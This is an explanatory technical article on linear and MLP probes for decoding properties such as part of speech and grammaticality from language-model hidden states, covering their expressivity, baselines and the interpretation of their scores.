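# Linear and Small Neural-Network Probes: Measuring How Easily a Property Can Be Decoded from a Hidden Layer

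## How a probe is trained on a frozen model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, such as a translation system or a language model, to predict some property of the network's input. The property might be a word's part of speech, the tense of a sentence's main verb, or whether the sentence is grammatical. If the probe predicts well on examples it did not train on, the internal activity contains information about the property that a classifier of that kind can pick up. The two common kinds are linear probes and MLP probes. A linear probe computes each class's score as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. An MLP probe is a small feed-forward network (a multi-layer perceptron), usually with one hidden layer. The two can perform differently on the same data, and much of the dispute over probing is about how to interpret the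 difference.

### Hidden states and frozen weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below it, usually mixing in information from other tokens. The vector a layer computes for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer. In current models, it has thousands of coordinates.

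Training pushed the coordinates of the hidden state towards whatever values helped the network translate or predict the next word. Nobody assigned them meanings, so a person can't tell from the hidden state of "saw" whether the word is a verb or a noun in a given sentence. Researchers don't know in advance which function would turn the vector into a label, so they learn one, called a probe, from labelled examples.

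The model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the probe trains. Fine-tuning would also adjust the model's weights to reduce the error on the new task. The model could then learn parts of speech during the experiment, so a high score would be poor evidence about what its hidden states contained beforehand.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives a notation for the setup. The model is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, and someone has already trained it on an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$ for a task of its own. Its representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The property is $z$, and the probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P = \{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$ pairs each input with its correct label. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted label $\hat{z}$. Training searches a probe family $\mathcal{V}$, meaning the set of functions that the researcher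 allows (all linear classifiers, say), for the member with the lowest average loss on the training examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_g\big(z^{(i)} \mid f_l(x^{(i)})\big)$$

Here $p_g$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The minimisation is over $g$ alone, because $f$ is frozen. The researcher then scores the trained probe on held-out examples. Belinkov writes this score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, because it depends on the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing data.

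### The procedure on one sentence

If the property is part of speech, the labels for the sentence "Anna saw a rusty saw" are proper noun, verb, determiner, adjective and noun. "Saw" appears first as a verb and then as a noun, so a probe given only each word's spelling could not label both correctly.

A probe's labels can come from human annotators or an automatic tagger, and its score can differ considerably between the two. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed translation systems, using both kinds of label for Arabic. On hidden states from a word-based Arabic–English system, their probe reached 80.31% accuracy with hand-annotated tags and 89.62% with the tagger's. The automatically tagged dataset also had more than five times as many training tokens (2.7 million against 0.5 million), so it is hard to say how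 much of the gap comes from the labels themselves.

Next the researcher runs the frozen model on the sentence and stores the hidden state of every token at every layer, together with each word's tag. A tokenizer may split a word such as "rusty" into "rust" and "y", which leaves two hidden states for one adjective. Researchers usually keep the hidden state of the last piece or average over the pieces. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) compared the two methods, using a linear probe for part-of-speech and morphological tags, and found the last state consistently better. This makes sense in a network that processes text from left to right, because only the last piece's state is computed after the whole word has been processed.

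A similar choice arises when the property belongs to a whole sentence, and its effect on the probe's accuracy can outweigh all others. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, trained an MLP probe to pick out which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. On an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 43.8% of the time when given the network's last state, and 88.8% when given the largest value of each coordinate across the sentence.

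Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and report all the results. In the two-layer translation encoders that Belinkov and colleagues studied, part-of-speech tags were easier to predict from layer 1 than from layer 2, even though adding the second layer improved the translations. Probing only the top layer would therefore have underrated the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found the opposite trend when they trained linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of the image. The error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with one tiny increase along the way. The contrast is not very surprising, because ResNet-50 had learned to output the image's class, whereas no one had trained the translation systems to output parts of speech.

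The researcher then splits the data into training, validation and test sets. If sentences are assigned at random, most word types (distinct word forms, however often each occurs) appear in both the training and the test set. A probe can then do well on the test by learning that vectors resembling those of "rusty" get the tag "adjective", without learning anything general about adjectives. When Belinkov and colleagues replaced a word-based Arabic encoder with one that builds words from characters, tagging accuracy rose by 14.3 points overall but by 37.6 points on words unseen in training. A test set full of familiar words would have hidden most of that difference. For their task of predicting the main verb's tense, Conneau and colleagues let each target verb form appear in only one part of the split. Later work added control tasks, which give each word type a fixed random label to measure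 memorisation directly.

Even with a careful split, a probe can learn shortcuts from the way researchers construct the examples. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) gave a probe a sentence vector and a word vector, and trained it to predict whether the word occurs in the sentence. When they drew the negative examples from the whole corpus, the probe tended to memorise which words were positive and which were negative, and to neglect the sentence. They fixed this by drawing negatives only from words that were positive examples elsewhere in the data.

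The researcher then trains the probe and uses the validation set to tune its settings. For a linear probe the cross-entropy loss is convex, so, as Alain and Bengio point out, training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. MLP probes lack this guarantee and have more settings to choose. Adi and colleagues tried networks with one, two and three layers, three activation functions, several hidden sizes and a range of learning rates, dropout rates and optimisers, and settled on one hidden layer as wide as the input. A narrower search could have produced lower scores from the same vectors. Probes on very wide layers can also become unmanageably large. Some early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, have a few million features, so Alain and Bengio kept only a fixed random subset of them.

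Researchers use the test set only after making all these choices, since tuning on it would inflate the result. For "Anna saw a rusty saw", the probes predict five tags per layer, which are pooled with the predictions for thousands of other sentences.

### What to compare the score with

The most common score is accuracy, the share of test items for which the probe's most probable label is correct. Cross-entropy also depends on the probability the probe gave the correct label. Suppose one probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.51 for the first "saw" and another gives it 0.99. Both are right, so they score the same on accuracy. With logarithms to base 2, however, the first has a loss of 0.97 bits and the second about 0.01. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 has a loss of 6.6 bits. Alain and Bengio trained on cross-entropy but mostly reported classification error,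 reasoning that error is often what people ultimately care about. Error is reasonable for a quick look at a network, but two layers can have the same accuracy and quite different losses, and later measures of information build on the loss.

Either number needs a point of comparison. Belinkov, for example, asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. The simplest comparison is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent label. In one of Adi and colleagues' tasks, the probe had to sort sentences into eight length bins, and this baseline was 20.1%. Probes trained on vectors from an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) reached 82% to 87%, a good result by comparison. Probes trained on averages of word vectors reached 45% to 65%, which the researchers had not expected.

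But the majority baseline is easy to beat. Conneau and colleagues balanced their tense data, so guessing gets 50%. A simple classifier that used only the words of the sentence got 77.7%, even though the target verbs in the test set never appeared in its training data. It could do this because the other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense, which was the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of test cases. A probe on the average of the input word vectors got 89.1%. An untrained LSTM on top of the same word vectors got 89.2%, and the same architecture trained on English–French translation got 89.5%. The trained network's score therefore mostly reflects what was already in the word vectors, and is not strong evidence that translation teaches a network about tense. Training did help with the number of the subject (singular or plural), raising accuracy from 85.8% to 90.3%.

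Adi and colleagues ran a similar check on word order. A probe trained on averaged word vectors predicted with 70% accuracy which of two words came first, even though averaging does not preserve order. When they removed the sentence vector and left only the two words, accuracy dropped by about 3 points, so most of the result came from some English words tending to precede others.

### Early work

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight trained logistic regression classifiers, a type of linear probe, on the hidden states of a translation network. The same year, Alain and Bengio called their own linear classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probes did better on deeper layers,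 even though no layer can contain more information about an image's class than the layer below it. They concluded that networks make information easier to use without adding to it.

Adi and colleagues, followed by Conneau and colleagues, turned probing into a way to compare sentence encoders. Conneau and colleagues built ten tasks, including predicting sentence length and detecting a swapped noun or verb, each with 100,000 training sentences. They made the training sets that large partly so they could train multi-layer probes, in case a network encodes a property non-linearly. By then, both linear and multi-layer probes were in use. Alain and Bengio chose linear probes to measure how linearly separable the classes were. Belinkov and colleagues chose an MLP because a non-linear classifier should be able to extract the useful information in good representations.

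Low scores are hard to interpret too. Adi and colleagues had assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not in a useful way. Conneau and colleagues then trained an LSTM to reproduce its input sentence, which would seem to require keeping track of the words. Their MLP probe could identify the target word from the trained LSTM's sentence vector only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the untrained LSTM. They guessed that the trained LSTM's vector contained the information in a form too complex for their probe.

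### Grammaticality in open-weight language models

Researchers still use much the same procedure. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences other than by the probability they assign to them. A grammatical sentence can be far less probable than an ungrammatical one, for example if the first is long and strange and the second is short with a common agreement error. They probed six base models, without instruction tuning, whose weights anyone can download. Two each came from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, and they had roughly one to nine billion parameters (the last figure in a name such as Gemma-2-9B gives the size in billions).

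The training data came from 50,000 sentences in newspaper text and Project Gutenberg books. A damaged copy of each was made by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling a run of five. Sentences too short for their assigned damage were dropped. The originals were labeled "grammatical" and the copies "ungrammatical". Some of these labels are wrong, as another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 6.28% of a sample of 5,000 damaged sentences as acceptable.

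The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state of the sentence's last token, usually the full stop. Its loss included an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Wang and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 80% of the data and used the other 20% to choose the strength of the penalty and the best layer. The best layer was generally towards the middle of the network.

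The study tests the probe on three English grammar benchmarks built by other researchers (BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym), not on more damaged sentences. This is a demanding test because an error like "The cats licked itself" does not look much like a random insertion or shuffle. In CoLA, 70.4% of the sentences are grammatical, so always guessing "grammatical" would be right 70.4% of the time. The study therefore reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The study compares the probe's score with the model's own log-probability for the sentence, divided by the sentence's length.

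The probes did better than log-probability on average, but not on every test. On BLiMP, their AUC ranged from about 0.71 to 0.79 across the six models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for log-probability. On CoLA, the 95% confidence intervals lay between 0.74 and 0.82 for the probes and between 0.62 and 0.70 for log-probability. SyntaxGym was harder, and the intervals for OLMo-3-7B overlapped, at 0.55 to 0.60 with the probe and 0.52 to 0.56 with log-probability, so the difference is uncertain. BLiMP's sentences come in minimally different pairs. When the task was to choose the better sentence of each pair, log-probability was more accurate than the probe in all six models on two of the twelve categories, ellipsis and the agreement of words like "themselves".

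Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probe detects grammatical errors in particular or anything wrong with a sentence. On pairs where both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible ("The actor won the battle" beside "The actor won the award"), the probe did clearly worse than log-probability, as a probe of grammar should. The English-trained probe also worked to some degree in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUC on Swedish was 0.83, against 0.66 for log-probability, while with Llama-3.2-1B on Japanese both scored 0.57. The rank correlation between probe scores and log-probabilities on the English benchmarks was between 0.09 and 0.47, so the probe was not simply recovering the probability.

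From this they conclude that language models acquire, "to some extent", an implicit distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The hedge is sensible because they assumed that a linear probe is the right instrument, and its score alone does not show how much more an MLP could have extracted. It also does not show whether the models use this direction in their hidden states when they produce text. Belinkov notes that researchers have taken a good probing result as a sign of the quality of a representation, of the readability of its information, or even of how the model performs its own task, often without defining these terms. These interpretations are claims of very different strength.

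## What a linear probe and an MLP probe can each read

A probe's architecture limits which encodings of a property it can detect. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) note in *Does My Representation Capture X?* that every probe architecture imposes a structural assumption, and that a linear probe can only do well if the label depends linearly on the hidden state. Linear and MLP probes are both simple enough that we can work out many of their limits by hand.

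### The two functions

Let $h$ be a hidden state with $d$ coordinates, and let the property have $k$ classes. A linear probe computes

$$\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $A$ is a $k \times d$ matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of $k$ constants, called biases. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the weights for class $i$. The softmax turns the $k$ scores into probabilities that add up to one, and it preserves their order, so the predicted label is the class with the highest score.

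The boundary between "verb" and "noun" is the set of hidden states where the two scores are equal, or $(a_v - a_n) \cdot h + (b_v - b_n) = 0$. This is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. Each class's region is therefore convex, meaning that if the probe labels two hidden states "verb", it also labels every point on the straight segment between them "verb". If infinitives and past-tense verbs form two clusters with the nouns exactly halfway between, no linear probe can label all three groups correctly. This is less of a problem with thousands of dimensions, because the nouns only have to lie to one side of both verb clusters along some direction.

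An MLP probe with one hidden layer of $m$ units computes

$$\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

where $W_1$ is $m \times d$, $W_2$ is $k \times m$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses exactly this function with 50 hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and outputs zero on one side of a hyperplane. The $m$ hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and within any one region the class scores are ordinary weighted sums. So an MLP probe is a patchwork of linear probes that meet continuously at the seams. Its boundaries consist of flat pieces, but they can bend or close around a cluster, and one class can own several separate territories.

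Many papers, including *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), shorten the formula to $\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h))$ and note that the biases are omitted for brevity. Implementing the short version literally gives a weaker probe. Without biases, doubling the hidden state doubles every score, so the predicted class depends only on the hidden state's direction, not its length.

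Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model with 1,024-dimensional hidden states, for 45 part-of-speech tags. Leaving out biases, their linear probe has $45 \times 1{,}024 = 46{,}080$ weights. Their MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has $1{,}000 \times 1{,}024 + 45 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}069{,}000$ weights, about 23 times as many. But with ten hidden units, the MLP probe has only 10,690 weights, less than a quarter as many as the linear probe.

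### Two bits and their exclusive or

Four points are enough to give an example of a property that an MLP probe can decode and a linear probe cannot. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 if a sentence's subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and $x_2$ is the same for the verb. The property is whether the subject and verb disagree in number, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Disagree? | ReLU$(x_1+x_2)$ | ReLU$(x_1+x_2-1)$ | First unit minus twice the second |
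|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe gives "disagree" the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + c$, which must be positive in the middle two rows and negative in the outer two. The outer rows require $c < 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c < 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c < 0$. The middle rows require $w_2 + c > 0$ and $w_1 + c > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. The two sums contradict each other, so no line separates the "disagree" points from the others.

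A logistic regression trained on these four rows does no better than guessing, even though the line $x_1 + x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gets three of them right. If all the weights start at zero, every row gets a probability of one half. Raising $w_1$ a little lowers the loss on the third row and raises it equally on the fourth. The same goes for $w_2$ on the second and fourth rows, and changing $c$ helps two rows and hurts two. Since the loss is convex, a point where no small change helps is the global minimum, so the best logistic fit is a constant one half, with a loss of one bit per example. Minimizing cross-entropy doesn't lead to the line above because the gain on three rows doesn't make up for the penalty on the fourth.

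A trained linear probe can score at chance even when another linear classifier would do better. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two bits in 64 dimensions with a random affine map (a linear map plus a shift) and trained probes to predict whether the bits were equal. Their linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, although a linear classifier can reach 0.75 on this task. A probe that could also use products of coordinates had perfect accuracy.

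Two ReLU units are enough to solve the problem, as the last column of the table shows. The hidden layer maps the four points to $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, where a straight line separates the classes. The separation depends on the second unit's bias of $-1$.

The example shows that a linear probe can't compute the XOR from the two bits alone, but it can still detect the XOR in a real network if the network has already computed it and stored it along its own direction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that such directions are common in language models. They could mislead a probe meant to find $x_1$. If $x_2$ is 0 throughout the training data, $x_1$ and the XOR are the same label, so the probe could learn the XOR instead and fail when $x_2$ is 1. In the toy network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, reading the XOR takes much larger weights (up to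 13.3 in size, compared with 4 for $x_1$). An L2 penalty would therefore favour $x_1$, which may partly explain why probes generalise better than Marks's observation would suggest.

### How much each family can fit

A wide enough MLP probe can approximate any continuous function of the hidden state on a bounded region as closely as we like. With one coordinate, each ReLU unit adds one kink to the curve, and the weights determine where the kink is and how sharp it is, so enough units can follow any continuous curve with short straight pieces. The general result is similar but harder to prove. Hewitt and Liang point out that this creates a problem for probing. If the hidden states preserve everything about the input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. That would include tasks that the network itself never does.

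The approximation result applies to the family of probes of all widths taken together, and a single probe with 50 or 1,000 units can represent a much more limited set of functions. The result also doesn't establish how wide the probe has to be, how many examples it needs, or whether gradient descent will find the right weights.

Linear probes can fit arbitrary labels too, if there are many dimensions and few examples. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of assigning two labels to $N$ points a hyperplane can reproduce. For points in general position (in $d$ dimensions, no $d+1$ of them on a common hyperplane, and no similar coincidences in fewer dimensions) the number is

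$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

out of $2^N$. With four points in two dimensions this gives 14 out of 16, and for the corners of a square the two missing labellings are XOR and its opposite. With 1,024 dimensions, a hyperplane can reproduce every labelling of up to 1,025 points. At 2,050 points it can reproduce exactly half of them, and at 2,200 fewer than one in a thousand.

A linear probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels drops sharply once the training examples sufficiently outnumber the dimensions of the hidden state. An unregularised linear probe trained on 500 examples of a 4,096-dimensional hidden state can fit the training labels perfectly even if they have been shuffled. Its training accuracy is then no evidence that the property can be decoded, so the probe has to be judged on held-out examples. Wang and colleagues trained their grammaticality probes on about 80,000 sentences,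 well past this transition.

Even a large dataset does not rule out memorisation, because a probe may only need to memorise one label per word type, not one per token. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 71.2% accuracy on a control task with random tags, so even this "simple" probe has considerable capacity.

### An MLP probe does not always contain the linear family

An MLP probe with enough hidden units can do everything a linear probe can and more. For 45 tags, 1,000 units are more than it needs, since 45 would be enough. Each unit can compute one tag's score plus a constant large enough to keep the sum positive for every hidden state in the dataset. The ReLU then leaves the sum unchanged, and the output layer subtracts the constant.

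An MLP probe with a narrow hidden layer may be unable to match a linear probe when there are thousands of classes. The scores for all examples form a table with one row per example and one column per class. The table's rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. An MLP probe with $m$ hidden units computes all its class scores from $m$ numbers, so the rank is at most $m$ (or $m+1$ with output biases). A linear probe computes them from the $d$ numbers in the layer being probed, so with $k$ classes the rank can reach the smaller of $d$ and $k$. If $m$ is well below both, some linear probes produce scores that no MLP probe of that width can reproduce.

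Some recent probes are or may be in this range. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses an MLP probe with 64 hidden units to decode the identity of words as well as their inflections, and a corpus can contain thousands of distinct words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses 1,024 hidden units to predict a token from the model's whole vocabulary, and compares this probe with decoders that apply the model's own output matrix. Vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries or more, and many current models have hidden states with more than 1,024 coordinates. In such a model, the MLP probe is not strictly the stronger decoder, regardless of its position on the ladder.

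It's not clear how much the rank limit matters in practice. It restricts which combinations of scores are possible, but doesn't by itself prevent any class from scoring highest. Even with two hidden units, any of a thousand classes can get the highest score if the classes' output weights are spread along an arc. The limit is more likely to affect cross-entropy than accuracy.

An MLP probe can also score lower than a linear probe for reasons unrelated to rank. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares logistic regression with an MLP probe that has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The MLP probe did worse on sparse bag-of-words vectors, which record only which words a text contains. We guess that it overfitted or stopped training too early. Either way, a score describes only the probe that training produced, and another probe in the same family might do better.

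### Families in between

The simplest way to shrink a linear probe is to limit the rank of $A$. Hewitt and Liang write $A = LR$, where $R$ reduces the hidden state to $\ell$ numbers and $L$ turns these into 45 scores. With $\ell = 10$, this probe has 10,690 weights, as many as the MLP probe with ten hidden units, which differs only in having a ReLU between its two matrices (biases aside). Ten numbers were enough for both probes to tell the 45 tags apart about as well as their full-sized versions. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.0% at rank 10 and 97.2% at full rank, and the MLP probe's was 97.2% with ten hidden units and 97.3% with 1,000.

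Ferreira and colleagues' probing software adds the nuclear norm of the weight matrix (the sum of its singular values) to the loss, which pushes the probe towards low rank without fixing the rank in advance. The strength of this penalty can be varied continuously to control a linear probe's complexity, whereas the rank can only be a whole number no larger than the number of classes.

Other properties concern two words at once. In a dependency tree, each word except the root depends on another word, called its head, which a probe can try to predict. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe scores word $j$ as the head of word $i$ with $h_j^\top A h_i$. This score is linear in each hidden state when the other is fixed, but it multiplies coordinates of one state by coordinates of the other, so the probe can detect agreement between two words. For example, if we code singular as $-1$ and plural as $+1$,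 the product of the two numbers is $+1$ when the words agree and $-1$ when they don't. The probe isn't small, though, because a full matrix $A$ for 1,024-dimensional states has 1,048,576 weights, nearly as many as the 1,000-unit MLP tagger.

A quadratic probe allows products of coordinates within a single hidden state. It solves the two-bit example exactly, because $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is the XOR. For 1,024 coordinates, a single quadratic score has 525,825 weights. Lee and Kondor needed 44 minutes to fit one on 512-dimensional states, and couldn't fit one on 768-dimensional states within their computing budget. The extra freedom also bought nothing on the property they tried, whether a word is singular or plural. Balanced accuracy was 0.917, compared with 0.919 for a linear probe. They therefore prefer a rank-one quadratic, which multiplies just two weighted sums and adds a linear score:

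$$\alpha\,(u \cdot h + u_0)(v \cdot h + v_0) + w \cdot h + w_0$$

This takes only 3,076 weights for 1,024 coordinates.

### A probe for whole syntax trees

The best-known quadratic probe is usually called a structural probe. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced it in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to test whether the geometry of the hidden states mirrors a sentence's dependency tree. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of edges on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" is next to "was" but four edges away from it in the tree. "Chef" is six words before "was" but only one edge away.

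The structural probe learns a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance between transformed hidden states matches the tree distance:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training minimises the average absolute difference between the predicted distance and the true tree distance over all pairs of words in a sentence. People often call this a linear probe because the transformation $B$ is linear, but the predicted distance is quadratic in the hidden states.

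Hewitt and Manning report that matching the squared distance works better in practice than matching the distance itself, and there is also a geometric reason to use it. Suppose each edge of the tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word sits at the sum of the unit steps on the path from the root. Two words then differ by one unit step for each edge on the path between them, so by Pythagoras the squared distance is exactly the number of edges. Ordinary straight-line distance can't reproduce most trees exactly.

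The researchers recovered a tree by connecting the words so that the total predicted distance was as small as possible (a minimum spanning tree), then measured the share of edges that were correct. On English newspaper text, the share was 82.5% for layer 15 of BERT-large, a transformer language model, and 77.0% for ELMo's first layer. Linking each word to the next one got 48.9%. A recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings got 59.8%, so training the network accounts for much of the result but not all of it. Reducing the 1,024 coordinates to 64 or 128 worked as well as keeping them all.

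White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, object that there is no reason to expect a network to store syntax in a form that suits a linear transformation. They replace the inner product behind the distance with a kernel, a function that acts like an inner product after some non-linear transformation of the inputs. Nobody has to write that transformation down, and the only thing to learn is still the matrix $B$, so the number of parameters stays the same. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the squared distance becomes

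$$2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. They tested this on a multilingual version of BERT in six languages. The share of correct edges rose in all six, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil, with smaller gains elsewhere. The polynomial kernel helped in only two languages and the sigmoid kernel in none. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and again found that an RBF probe suits BERT better than a linear one.

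White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. We don't think this follows from the RBF result. The RBF distance always increases with $\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j\rVert$, although it levels off. For any given $B$, the linear and RBF probes therefore put all pairs of words in the same order, from nearest to farthest. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so both probes produce the same tree, and the linear probe can predict every tree that the RBF probe can.

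The improvement must then come from training. Because the RBF distance levels off, errors on far-apart words have little influence on $B$, so training fits $B$ mainly to near neighbours, which the share of correct edges measures. White and colleagues mention this effect as a partial explanation. It is also consistent with the results on their other metric, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs. On that metric, the RBF kernel was the best of the four in only two languages, and in English it was worse than the linear probe (0.721 against 0.738).

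### An argument for polynomial probes

Most of these families are somewhat ad hoc, and Lee and Kondor try to derive the right ones from a principle. They start with two language models that give identical output scores on every input. Each model computes its scores by multiplying its final hidden state by an output matrix. If both matrices have full rank and the hidden states span the whole space, then an invertible linear map takes one model's hidden states to the other's. If the output layers have biases, the map may also include a shift, which makes it affine.

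Lee and Kondor argue that a probe family should be able to find the same properties in both models, since the two behave identically. So if a function $f(h)$ belongs to the family, $f(Ch + t)$ should too, for every invertible matrix $C$ and every shift $t$. Otherwise a property might look accessible in one set of coordinates and inaccessible in another. In their example, a probe restricted to 50 chosen products of coordinates became far worse than guessing the mean ($R^2$ of $-18.3$) when they changed the coordinates without choosing new products.

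Their other requirement is that the probe be shallow, which they take to mean that the possible scores form a finite-dimensional linear space, consisting of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. They prove that the only spaces of continuous functions meeting both requirements, apart from the trivial one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes and degree 2 gives full quadratic ones.

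The proof goes roughly as follows:

- A finite-dimensional space that is closed under shifts contains only smooth functions, and it also contains their derivatives. It follows that every function in it is a sum of exponentials multiplied by polynomials (with sines and cosines counting as exponentials).
- The space must also be closed under stretching. Stretching $e^{x}$ gives $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on, none of which is a combination of the others. A finite-dimensional space has no room for them all, so only the polynomials survive.
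- Mixing the coordinates turns one polynomial of the highest degree into all the others. For example, replacing $x_1$ by $x_1 + x_2$ in $x_1^2$ produces the product $x_1x_2$. Derivatives then supply every lower degree.

Lee and Kondor tested the hierarchy on subject-verb agreement, using three small Pythia language models (70, 160 and 410 million parameters). For each word, they computed the scores of 30 linear probes for part of speech, number, tense and similar properties. They then trained a second classifier on the subject's and verb's combined 60 scores to decide whether the two words agree in number. The table gives the AUC.

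| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-one quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-one quadratic beats the linear classifier by 17 to 20 points. The full quadratic includes every rank-one quadratic as a special case, so its lower scores must come from overfitting. Its training AUC was at least 0.995 for every model.

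This is good evidence that a product is useful when the label is a product, but weaker evidence about how language models represent agreement. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences, to stop the classifier from recognising sentences. The model therefore never processed the two words together and couldn't compute whether they agree. If it had, a linear probe might have been able to read the answer. The experiment is essentially the two-bit example with real hidden states. The linear classifier beats chance here, probably because singular words are more common than plural ones, so two high "singular" scores are a sign of agreement.

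Our main reservation about the theorem is that the invariance requirement does not rule out MLP probes. Put $Ch + t$ into the first layer of an MLP probe and we get

$$W_1(Ch + t) + b_1 = (W_1C)h + (W_1t + b_1)$$

which is the first layer of another MLP probe of the same width. The family of MLP probes with 50 hidden units is thus closed under every affine change of coordinates, just like the linear family. The theorem excludes it only because it isn't a finite-dimensional linear space. Adding two 50-unit probes generally takes 100 units. It is not obvious why a family of probes should have to be closed under addition, since nobody adds probes together when running an experiment. Lee and Kondor's own favourite fails this test as well, because the sum of two rank-one quadratics usually has rank two. In its defence, the rank-one family does at least lie inside a finite-dimensional space, the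 full quadratics, and no such space contains the MLP probes.

The invariance also applies only to the family of probes, not to the training procedure. If a change of coordinates halves one coordinate of the hidden state, an equivalent linear probe has to double the corresponding weight. Weight decay (an L2 penalty) then penalises that weight four times as much, so training will generally produce a probe that isn't equivalent to the original. Only rotations, reflections and, if the bias is exempt from the penalty, shifts leave the penalty unchanged. Lee and Kondor used regularised logistic regression, so their linear probes were not exactly invariant either.

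One experiment measured how much the choice of coordinates matters by changing them at random 20 times and retraining each kind of probe every time. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.0008 for the linear probe, 0.0011 for the rank-one quadratic probe, and 0.19 for an MLP probe with a similar number of parameters. The MLP probe's average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.97 for the linear probe. This seems to us a better practical argument against small MLP probes than the theorem is. But since the MLP family is invariant to these changes, the instability must come from training, and better optimisation might reduce it.

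The exact symmetry holds only at the last layer, where a single matrix turns hidden states into output scores. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that in earlier layers the relevant symmetries may be weaker, richer or only approximate, and might then allow richer families of probes. The case for polynomial probes is much more tentative in the middle layers, where researchers often find the best probing results, as Wang and colleagues did for grammaticality.

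## Checking whether the probe has memorised the task

An MLP probe that tags 97% of words correctly may be decoding parts of speech that the network has computed, or it may have learned which tag goes with each word from its own training labels. The second is possible because an expressive enough probe can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the input, even if the layer only distinguishes one word from another. In that case, the probe would do about as well on any other layer that distinguishes words, so its accuracy would be poor evidence about this one.

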